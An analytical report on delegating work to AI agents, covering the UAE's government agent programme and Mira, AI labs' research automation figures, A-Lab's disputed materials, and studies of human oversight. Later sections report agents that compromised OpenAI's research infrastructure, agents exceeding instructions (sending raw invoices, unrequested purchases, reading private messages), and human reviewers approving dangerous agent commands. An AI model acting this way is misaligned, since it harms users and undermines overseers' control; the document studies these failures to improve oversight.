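Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a deputy prime minister, oversees the project, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, leads the task force. In May the Cabinet approved a first list of services to convert. It also told each ministry to form a team to carry out the change, set targets and choose indicators for assessing it, according to Zawya's *UAE to use Agentic AI in 50% of government operations*.

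Al Gergawi then presented the plan to more than 400 officials. According to *Al Gergawi* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, the government wants to make complex decisions ten times as fast, improve their accuracy and quality by 100%, and give its 80,000 federal employees the productive capacity of 800,000.

Two workshops followed in August. One covered policy and strategy and adopted the principle "human leads, AI enables" (WAM, *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government*, 2026). The other launched a design guide for public services. Under the guide, an agent should explain the steps to the customer, get approval before acting and pass difficult cases to an employee. The customer should also be able to object or make corrections (Khaleej Times, *UAE launches unified guide for designing government services powered by Agentic AI*, 2026).

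On November 25 the Cabinet approved a full strategy and FedAI, a shared platform on which ministries will build and run their agents. Two days later the government announced the platform's first 17 partners, from the UAE and abroad (Gokulan, 2026, *UAE's next AI leap*). A shared platform could make it easier to record what agents do and to stop a faulty one everywhere at once. But when several ministries use the same agent, its mistakes will affect all of them.

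WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) gives the strategy's main targets. Most of them are hard to interpret:

| Target | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Move 50% of operations, services and procedures to models supported by agents | The result depends on what the government counts |
| Train 80,000 federal employees | Finishing a course doesn't show that someone can supervise an agent |
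| Cut the time for operations and for developing strategies by at least 50% | Staff time could fall by half while applicants wait as long as before |
| Improve the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90% | A ministry that is right 95% of the time can't become 90% more accurate, though it could cut its errors by 90%, from 5% to 0.5% |
| Run at least 90% of agent systems on secure government infrastructure | This protects data but doesn't make decisions more accurate |

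### What "50%" could mean

Federal agencies completed more than 308 million transactions through 1,633 digital services in the past year, according to *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026). Half would be about 817 services or 154 million transactions. If the 100 busiest services handled 60% of all transactions, the government could put agents into more than half of its transactions by converting only 6% of its services. It could instead convert the 817 least-used services and leave most transactions unchanged.

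Internal work is even harder to count, because procurement could be counted as one operation or as thousands of separate purchases. In May Al Gergawi set separate 50% targets for public services and for internal operations such as finance and procurement, so a ministry could easily meet one target and miss the other.

The percentage also doesn't show what the agents do. An agent might fill in a form, prepare a decision for an official, or make the decision itself. Suppose a government handles a million applications a year and sends half of them through an agent that makes a mistake in 1% of cases. In each row of this table, agents handle 50% of applications and make 5,000 mistakes a year:

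| What the agent does | What a mistake looks like | When it leads to a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fills in the form | A form contains the wrong income or address | When the applicant and the official both miss it |
| Prepares the decision | An official receives a bad recommendation | When the official accepts it |
| Makes the decision | An applicant gets the wrong answer | Immediately |

Preparing decisions can give an agent nearly as much influence as making them. If an agent makes 5,000 bad recommendations and officials reject only one in ten, 4,500 wrong decisions remain. Applicants can appeal wrongful refusals, but they have no reason to complain about wrongful approvals.

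The government's language fits all three rows. Sheikh Mohammed spoke in April of AI that decides, and The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) describes FedAI as letting AI manage government processes with little human intervention. The November strategy, however, counts work that agents "support", which could include filling in forms. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, considers 50% achievable if it means services that AI assists, especially simple ones with many users. He thinks problems of trust and accountability still hinder fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

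Ministries have good reason to choose the easier meaning, since their own teams pick the indicators and the government rewards fast adoption. A ministry that reached 50% by having agents fill in forms might make applying much easier without giving agents any real power over applicants. But the public couldn't distinguish that ministry from one where agents made half the decisions unless the government published separate figures for each kind of work.

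### What is running now

The government launched its first four agents in May, for procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes them mostly as helping staff. The customer service agent, for example, finds information for the employee who answers the customer, and the tax agent helps verify and review data. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs was also running about 140 AI assistants by then. In September the Cabinet approved its own adviser, made up of 32 assistants that analyse policies and laws and recommend what to do. So most of these agents seem to prepare work for people. A recommendation to audit a company can still matter a great deal to that company, even if an official has to approve it.

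The most specific results come from the industry ministry. According to Khaleej Times' *From passports to grades to doctor visits, Mira will handle it all* (2026), the ministry cut the number of fields that customers fill in from 275 to zero. Preparing an application for a customs exemption now takes one minute instead of 15, and the changes free up about 14,600 hours of staff time a year. That is roughly the work of eight full-time employees, which is useful but far from a tenfold increase in capacity. Some of the improvement may have come from dropping unnecessary questions, which doesn't require an agent. The figures measure only speed and effort, not how often the ministry grants an exemption to the wrong company or refuses a qualifying one.

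The largest public service will be Mira, an assistant that ministers unveiled on November 23. It will let people ask for government services in ordinary language. It opens to the public in phases from March 2027, and officials say it will offer every government service before the end of that year. If this includes all 1,633 digital services, ministries will have to add more than 160 a month, which leaves little time to test each one.

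In one demonstration, a father was about to travel, and Mira checked his family's passports, found that a child's passport had expired and applied for a new one. It then renewed the father's identity card and issued a residence visa for the family's driver. In another, an employer told Mira to renew a worker's permit and raise his salary, and Mira paid the fee on the employer's instruction.

According to the official guide, as reported in Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI agent Mira can carry out govt services for you* (2026), Mira won't make a payment without the user's prior approval, and some procedures may still need a government agency to step in. These rules protect the father from paying for something he didn't want, but they don't settle whether an official, a fixed rule or another agent decides if the driver gets a visa. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the father is an approver, while the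 official responsible for visas might be an approver too or only an observer.

### An application from start to finish

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, offer a way to see how much authority an agent has at each stage. They combine the five user roles from Feng and colleagues with five levels of what they call agency, meaning what the agent can see and affect:

1. The agent works only with the text someone gives it.
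2. It can use safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields.
3. It can read outside records but not change them.
4. It can make changes that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft.
5. It can take actions that are costly to undo, such as changing an official record or making a payment.

Safin and Balta point out that an application is a chain of steps: intake, verification, analysis, decision and notification. Suppose Hassan, a taxi driver, applies for a rent subsidy of $300 a month, open to households earning less than $2,000 a month.

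| Step | What an agent could do | Agency level | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Fill in the form from government records | 4 | Hassan corrects the draft |
| Verification | Compare his income with his employer's reports, and his rent with the lease | 3 | The agency asks Hassan about any difference |
| Analysis | Apply the income limit and draft a recommendation | 4 | An official can open the records behind it |
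| Decision | Grant or refuse the subsidy | 5 | An official decides every refusal |
| Notification | Send the answer and start the payments | 5 | The letter gives the reason and explains how to appeal |

The government could hand over the first three steps to an agent without letting it do anything that is hard to undo. It could also let the agent record a decision as pending until an official confirms it. Safin and Balta call this write staging, and it lowers the agent's level from 5 to 4 because the official can discard a bad draft.

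They also distinguish two ways to bring in a person. A checkpoint always stops the process at a fixed step, while escalation stops it only when the agent judges that it can't or shouldn't continue. Escalation takes much less of the officials' time, but it misses mistakes the agent makes confidently. Suppose Hassan's employer reports a one-off bonus as regular monthly pay. The agent sees an income well above the limit and confidently refuses him. A checkpoint on refusals could catch this, provided the official looks at the pay record and not just the recommendation.

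According to Safin and Balta, the weakest step limits the whole process, so improving another step may change nothing. Suppose ten officials each decide 20 applications a day, and agents raise the number of applications ready for a decision from 200 a day to 1,000. The agency still finishes only 200 a day, and the other 800 wait. To keep up, each official would have to decide 100 a day, which would cut the time for each case from 24 minutes to less than five. The agency would then probably face pressure to let officials approve cases without reading them, or to let agents decide.

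A weak step limits accuracy too. Robodebt's yearly averages failed at the verification step. Suppose verification is right 80% of the time, the other four steps are right 99% of the time, and no step corrects another's mistakes. The agency then handles about 77% of applications correctly. Making the other four steps perfect would raise this only to 80%, but raising verification to 99% would bring it to 95%.

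Verification matters even more if customers no longer fill in any fields. They can't make typing mistakes, but they may not notice that the government has an old address or the wrong salary for them, and the same error could appear in every application they make.

### Narrower projects

Other public bodies have given agents smaller jobs. Safin and Balta describe an organisation whose agent sorts incoming documents, summarises them and emails each one to the responsible department. The designers first planned for an expert to approve every email. As the system became more accurate, they dropped this step from the working version, and experts now see only the documents the system is unsure about. The agent works mostly alone, but if it sends an invoice to the wrong department, someone there can forward it.

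Their other example matches people who need money for a project with public funding programmes. Applicants check the agent's description of their project before the search, and the system shows them when it can't establish whether they qualify. The agent doesn't award any money, but an agent also turns each programme's written criteria into rules a computer can run, and nobody approves the rules one by one. If a rule is wrong, the system could hide a programme from everyone who qualifies, and they might never learn they could have applied.

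Britain also started with one area of government. In January 2026 it chose Anthropic to build an assistant for the GOV.UK website that would first help people look for work. A narrow start lets a government find common mistakes while few people depend on the agent, but everyone else waits longer for better services.

### Speed, accountability and the right to object

UAE officials argue that waiting is itself risky. Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI, warned that governments that fall behind could face "a widening capability gap", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE rolls out 4 AI agents to run public services* (2026). Al Gergawi stressed the benefits to the economy and the time people would save, which they could spend with their families or on starting businesses.

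The argument about saving time is the stronger of the two. An employer who waits weeks for a work permit loses money, and the worker loses wages. The UAE also competes for investors and skilled workers, so faster permits may give it an advantage. But a government that starts a year later doesn't necessarily fall behind for good, since it can copy what worked elsewhere and avoid what didn't.

The UAE is better prepared than most countries to move fast. Manish Ranjan of the research firm IDC told Computer Weekly that it largely has the computing capacity it needs, which few governments have. He expects the hardest part, redesigning workflows and policies, to take several years. The deadline may help by forcing ministries to connect their systems, but it could also push them to convert a service before they have fixed its weakest step. The original plan called for a phased introduction based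 on continuous assessments, so ministries should be able to delay a service that does badly if they are willing to miss the target.

The main concern about accountability is that nobody may take responsibility for a mistake. A single refusal could involve Mira, a ministry's own agent, the shared platform and a model from an outside company. Safin and Balta warn that when one agent passes work to another, errors become harder to trace than when a person makes the decision. Ranjan recommends settling in advance which decisions an agent may make alone, which need human review and which people must make. The six security agencies advised organisations in May to use agents only for low-risk tasks. That would presumably allow an agent to book a vaccination, but not to refuse a residence permit.

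Applicants also need a way to contest a decision. The August guide promises that customers can object or make corrections, which is a good start and goes further than Robodebt's letters did. But if the ministry handles an objection by running the same agent on the same records, it will probably get the same answer. The applicant needs an official who can gather new facts and, after that, an independent body that can overturn the ministry's decision. Appeals also need to be quick, because most people in the UAE are foreign citizens, and someone who wrongly loses a residence permit could have to leave their job and the country before the appeal is over.

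Ranjan is particularly worried about bias because the UAE's population speaks many languages. In one of the November demonstrations, Mira switched to Tagalog, a language of the Philippines, to guide a worker through signing her employment contract. This could help the worker a great deal if she reads neither Arabic nor English. But if Mira explained a clause wrongly, the worker might not find out until she had a dispute with her employer. The government could look for such problems by having fluent speakers check a sample of conversations in each language, and by comparing success rates for similar applications across languages.

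The UAE could make many services much faster without letting an agent refuse anyone. An agent could immediately renew a passport for someone whose details haven't changed, and send every likely refusal to an official. Officials would also need to check a random sample of approvals, since nobody else is likely to report a passport that the agent shouldn't have issued.

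## Research: delegating experiments and scientific judgement

An official who doubts an agent's permit decision can check the rule and the applicant's records, but a researcher often has nowhere to look up the right answer because finding it is the purpose of the work. AI companies have nevertheless delegated a growing share of their own research to agents, and in autumn 2026 two of them published figures on how well this was going.

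### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

These were real tasks that OpenAI's research staff gave their agents. The report builds on OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), which explained how the company judged success in September. OpenAI used an AI classifier to determine whether the agent had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It counted only tasks whose real outcome it could find, and left out those where the classifier's result was uncertain.

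Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes can make a large difference to the reported success rate. Suppose the outcome is unclear for 50 of 100 tasks, and agents succeed at 23 of the other 50, or 46%. The true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 23% to 73%. The unclear cases probably include much of the most open-ended work, so the published figures are better evidence about tasks that are easy to check than about open-ended ones.

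OpenAI also acknowledges that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If agents succeed at 79% of easier tasks and 25% of harder ones, their average success rate would rise from 52% to 68% without any improvement in the agents if the share of easier tasks grew from half to four-fifths.

The success rate does vary that much. This table combines OpenAI's breakdown with figures from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some of the categories are broader than others. A training run is the long computation that produces a model.

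| Work | Tasks completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves finished models | 25% |

Agents did worst at writing code that serves models. Engineers can easily find failures in this code by testing it, but tests don't make it easier to write. Mistakes in monitoring are harder to notice. If an agent wrongly reports that a training run is healthy, nobody may find out until the run has wasted days of computing. TechRadar also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

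People still supply most of the ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), researchers on the first stage of training credited people with every key idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

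### Google DeepMind's figures

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant overall acceleration of the lab's AI research. AI wrote more than 75% of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). The share of changes that people fully delegated to AI rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, and a person checks every change before release.

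This is compatible with OpenAI's 46%, because OpenAI measured success only on tasks that people had chosen to give to agents, while DeepMind counted all code changes. If a lab's engineers gave agents 26 of every 100 changes and the agents completed 46% of those alone, that would be only about 12 of the 100.

DeepMind found no acceleration, but its evidence can't rule out a modest one. That evidence included a survey of only 12 senior staff and an index built from 92 tests. The index rose about 30% faster after April 1, 2026 than before, but the difference was not statistically significant.

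At the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that AI was driving the lab's recent gains by helping to build its successors (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He said people would continue to oversee the process. According to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, he didn't explain how the lab used AI this way, and he also credited investments and bets made six or seven months earlier. AI's contribution may have grown since October, but the interview included no measurements to show it.

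METR found a much clearer effect at Anthropic. According to Infobae, METR estimated after an 11-week review that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Even there, none of the research tasks that Anthropic measured ran entirely without people.

### Why a checked proof needs no explanation

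In mathematics, a computer can sometimes check the whole result. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether n variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. Under the hypothesis, any method must take at least 2^(δn) steps on the hardest cases, for some fixed δ above zero. Refuting it requires showing that 3-SAT can be solved faster than this however small δ is.

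OpenAI's refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language in which every step of an argument must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules. A fairly small program checks each step. If it accepts the proof, the theorem is true, whether the AI reasoned well, guessed or copied the idea. People can trust the result without knowing how the AI found the proof, so the AI's opacity does little harm here.

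People must still check that the formal statement matches what they meant. For 3-SAT, the statement has to define what counts as a step. Suppose it counted any multiplication as one step, however long the numbers. Squaring a number roughly doubles its length, so a two-digit number squared 50 times in a row would have more than a quadrillion digits, and an algorithm could do an enormous amount of work in very few steps. Lean would correctly accept a proof about this imaginary computer, but the proof would not apply to real ones. An expert therefore has to read the definitions and the statement, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

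Mathematicians may still want to know why a theorem is true, since the reason can help them prove others. Researchers posted simpler proofs of the 3-SAT result within days, but they didn't have to understand the first proof before relying on it.

### Research that nobody can check this way

Few scientific results have a formal statement that a computer can check. Researchers can sometimes use a weaker check, such as comparing a new program with an old one. A field report by OpenAI and academic partners describes how agents rewrote a widely used program that matches fragments of genetic material to their place in a genome. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* reports that the new version agreed with the original on more than 99.8% of 10,000 yeast fragments. This is good evidence that the agents copied the original faithfully, but any scientific error in the original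 is probably in the copy too. Across the report's eight projects, the agents finished well-defined tasks quickly but couldn't reliably judge whether the results were scientifically correct.

A numerical score is another partial check. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy spent months adjusting the training of a small language model by hand, then let an agent work on it overnight. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, the agent found improvements he had missed. He concluded that researchers should leave the work to agents where there is an objective measure, but he expects weaker results where there isn't.

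AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test of that harder kind of work. The researchers gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The papers' original authors reviewed what the agents wrote and firmly rejected both results.

The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. They left more than half of their budget for AI models unspent. The AI reviewers they consulted had pointed out many of the same problems as the human experts, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

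Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. But the test shows agents failing at deciding whether a line of research is still worth pursuing, a skill that most benchmarks leave out.

The choice of a research question is especially hard to check because nobody sees the results of the questions not chosen. If an agent recommends one experiment out of ten and it produces a modest discovery, researchers can't tell whether one of the other nine would have produced a major one. Safety judgements have a similar problem. A model that behaves well in 1,000 tests may behave badly in a situation that nobody tested, and the researcher has to decide whether 1,000 tests are enough.

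### A-Lab's new materials

A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, runs physical experiments. It has three robotic arms and eight furnaces and cost $2 million, according to Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab*. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that A-Lab made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted in 17 days. With some human help, the total rose to 43.

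The laboratory worked in a loop:

1. It took a target from the Materials Project, a database that includes compounds which computers predict to be stable but which nobody has recorded making.
2. AI proposed a recipe based on published ones.
3. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured how the product scattered X-rays.
4. Software compared the measurement with the pattern it expected from the target and estimated how much of the product was the target.
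5. If the target made up less than half of the product, the laboratory adjusted the recipe and tried again.

X-rays scatter from a crystal at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, producing a pattern of peaks. To identify a sample, a chemist proposes a structure, calculates its pattern and adjusts the details to match the measured one, a process called Rietveld refinement. A good fit doesn't prove that the proposed structure is right, because different structures can produce almost the same pattern.

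Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through all 43 materials and concluded that none was new. Seven were only partial successes, with less than half of the target in the product. Of the 36 full successes, 35 had at least one of these problems:

| Problem | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fitted the measurement very poorly | 18 |
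| The structure used for the fit was not the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms had the predicted arrangement, and a version with a random arrangement was already known | 24 |
| The compound was already in the main database of known crystals | 3 |

Mg₃NiO₄ shows how a successful experiment can lead to a false claim. The Materials Project predicted that its magnesium and nickel atoms would occupy separate, regular positions. That arrangement should produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21 degrees, but A-Lab's measurement didn't have one. If the two metals are mixed at random, the product is just a blend of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for years.

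The size of the crystal's repeating unit fits the blend. It is 4.214 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) wide in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, and in a blend it changes roughly in proportion to the mixture. A-Lab's sample measured 4.203. The share of nickel among the metal atoms should therefore be:

(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26

This is very close to the one-quarter the recipe called for. The robots had mixed and heated the ingredients properly, but A-Lab misidentified the product.

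In other cases, the X-ray measurement could hardly have distinguished the predicted structure from a known one. A-Lab claimed five new compounds of lead and antimony, each with another metal. Chemists had described versions of all five in the 1980s, with some of the atoms randomly arranged. For the compound containing tin, the predicted and known structures have nearly identical X-ray patterns, partly because tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally.

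Leeman and colleagues praised the robots and the AI's recipes. They attributed the false claims largely to looking for evidence that the target was present without properly checking whether known materials could explain the same measurement. Their own analysis is weakened by having to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they don't call their fits definitive. But whoever claims a new material has to show that known ones can't explain the data.

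Gerbrand Ceder, who helped lead A-Lab, published a response with new evidence that the products contained the right ingredients, according to VentureBeat. He conceded that a person could do a better refinement, and said the paper's aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. The new evidence doesn't settle the main objection, because a random blend can contain the same elements as the predicted compound. The paper showed that a laboratory could plan and carry out syntheses for 17 days with little help, but not that it could recognise a discovery.

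The critics needed the measurements that A-Lab had published and the structures it had published as fits to them, but they didn't need to know how its software had reached its conclusions.

### Autonomous laboratories in 2026

In 2024, autonomous laboratories were mostly custom-built demonstrations of experiments that were fairly easy to automate, according to Human Progress. General-purpose language models can now design some of the experiments these laboratories run. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed about 36,000 mixtures for making a protein without living cells, and that Ginkgo's automated laboratory had tested them. The best mixtures cut the cost of making the protein by 40%.

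This task was safer to delegate than A-Lab's because the test protein's glow shows how much a mixture has produced, and a bad mixture wastes only a few drops of liquid. The agent also didn't have to decide whether it had discovered anything. But the result covers only one protein, and a mixture that works well for it may work badly for others.

Companies are also planning larger laboratories for materials. In December 2025 Google DeepMind said it would open one in Britain during 2026, where robots could make and examine hundreds of materials a day under researchers' supervision. Checking the results could easily become the slowest part. A-Lab's builders said it could test up to 200 samples a day. If an expert needed an hour to interpret each one, a day's samples would require 25 experts working eight hours each. Software could instead compare every sample with known materials and send experts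 only those that still look new.

Google DeepMind makes a similar point about scientific ideas in an essay on the "validation bottleneck". In one of its examples, Co-Scientist, an agent that proposes hypotheses, reached the same insight as a research team whose work it hadn't seen. DeepMind says that having the insight earlier would have saved the team years. But the team knew the hypothesis was right only because it had already done the experiments. Another laboratory given the same hypothesis would still have to test it.

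### How a research error reaches later AI systems

A mistake in AI research can spread further than a mistake in one product, which usually harms that product's users until the company fixes it. The research mistake can enter a model that many products use, and can then affect the research behind the next model.

Suppose an agent writes a test of whether models mislead their users, but the test covers only short conversations. A lab uses it to choose between two training methods. The method that scores better produces a model that is honest in short conversations but misleading in long ones. The lab adopts that method, and 50 products use the model. The model also writes training examples for its successor and helps design the next set of tests. If those tests also leave out long conversations, the successor could have the same fault and still pass.

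Replacing the first model wouldn't remove the fault, because its training examples would still be in use. The lab would have to find every dataset, test and decision that the model had influenced. The faulty test would also keep producing good scores, which could delay the search.

A-Lab's errors had already spread in a similar way from one stage of research to the next. A-Lab took its targets from the Materials Project, which contains no compounds with randomly arranged atoms, so an orderly version of a known material can look new. This problem affected 24 of A-Lab's 36 full successes. Leeman and colleagues noticed similar cases in the small part they examined of GNoME, a Google DeepMind database of up to 2.2 million predicted crystals. A new prediction model trained on A-Lab's results could have learned to propose more such materials.

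Mathematicians can trace such errors more easily. Many results in computer science assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis and lost their support when it was disproved. But papers normally state such assumptions, so other researchers can work out which results are affected. A trained model contains no list of the experiments and judgements that shaped it, so the lab has to keep one.

Stopping the affected work may not be enough either. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training and paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on its Astra model because of the model's possible hacking abilities. OpenAI reported that, in the training work it analysed, the computing used for Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but about 85% of the freed computing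 went to other models. Moving the work can be sensible if the problem lies in one model, but if it lies in a test or dataset that all the models share, the lab would carry the problem into the other models.

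## What human review and explanations can catch

In most of these eight cases, an organisation relied on human review of a system's actions, explanations of those actions, or both. But reviewers have limited time and attention, and a convincing explanation can be false.

### How much people can review

Suppose a benefits agency's software makes 1,200 decisions an hour, and an official needs three minutes to check one. The agency would need 60 officials to check every decision, or three to check a random 5%.

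If 20 of the 1,200 decisions are wrong, the chance that the 5% sample contains at least one of them is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. On average it contains one, and the other 19 take effect without review. If officials recognise only half of the errors they read, their chance of finding any in an hour falls to about 40%. Over an eight-hour day with 160 errors, it rises to 98%. Random checks are therefore a good way to discover that a system has a fault, but they do little to protect the people whose cases it decides wrongly.

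The agency could instead send officials the cases most likely to be wrong. If the riskiest 5% contained 15 of the 20 errors, the same three officials would see 15 errors an hour. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, not just on the reviewers' competence. But this selection misses errors the AI makes confidently, like the one about Hassan's bonus. The agency should keep some of the officials' time for random cases, which can show what the risk scores miss.

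People who supervise agents directly face a similar limit. Span of control is the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to agents, and ask how many a person can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. If each agent needs two minutes of an engineer's attention every ten minutes, five agents take up all her time and leave none for surprises. Whenever two agents need her at once, one has to wait or go unchecked. Critical work needs closer supervision, so one person can oversee fewer agents doing it.

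### Why people stop noticing errors

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people with the tasks that designers couldn't automate. The operator of an automated plant has to watch it and take over when something goes wrong, but she may not know what it has been doing. She also rarely practises running it, and gets less practice as the automation improves.

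Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that agents erode the skills of the people who oversee them. They recommend that reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the work without AI. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the organisation can estimate that they catch roughly 60% of real ones, provided the planted errors are about as hard to spot. Some of the evidence that agents erode skills is self-reported, and people may adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise.

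Even skilled, alert reviewers can fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on medical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

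A hospital could reduce this bias by having radiologists record their own reading before they see the AI's, though the AI would then save them little time. Public officials may need similar protection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people decided pretrial cases with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score made their decisions no more accurate and, in some conditions, widened the racial gap.

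### Three tests of people reviewing agents

Anthropic tested how often people notice a dangerous command among an agent's ordinary requests for permission. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

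Adding the testers' review to the automated check would have helped very little. The automated check missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only six of those, so together they would have stopped 89.6%. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. People protecting their own files would probably be more careful, but they seem unlikely to catch nearly everything.

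People did better when they had a finished program to examine. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests didn't reveal. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 hidden faults. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the program at four or five out of five.

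In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the supplied tests, but they often chose a check that couldn't reveal the fault. One program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's bill. Running the supplied example again showed nothing wrong, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have produced a balance other than zero. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners 17%, while experience with agents made no clear difference. Firms should therefore choose reviewers for their knowledge of the work rather than their experience with the tool.

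Better information can make review much more effective. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies actions that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what came before. In its example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The request looks fine because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary.

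In one experiment, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the user's original instruction, the file's history and the combined effect of sending it approved 24.2%. With this extra information, the median decision time rose from 16.3 to 33.2 seconds, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. Most of the improvement came from having the facts. Volunteers who got them as a plain list of events approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests, and the difference from 24.2% could be due to chance.

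Real reviewers may well do worse than these volunteers, because a person who has seen a thousand safe requests in a row has little reason to expect an unsafe one. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes much of the research on oversight for either using artificial checking tasks or containing no experiments.

### Should a person approve every action?

The best argument for having a person approve each of an agent's actions is that they can stop harm before it happens. The person also knows what they intended the agent to do, which may be much narrower than what it has permission to do. Mitchell and colleagues add that nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance, so someone has to judge the actions as the agent works.

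An experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) supports the case for human review. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the user's instructions. All seven would have gone ahead without review, but people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of them and still allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

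Another group set rules beforehand for spending, deleting, sending and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. For 81% of the rules they chose "ask" instead of "never", and then they usually said yes when the assistant asked. Yan assigned some of this group without randomising, which weakens the comparison. The task was also much easier than the one Anthropic's testers had, because it involved only 18 actions, described in plain language, and more than a third of them were unrequested.

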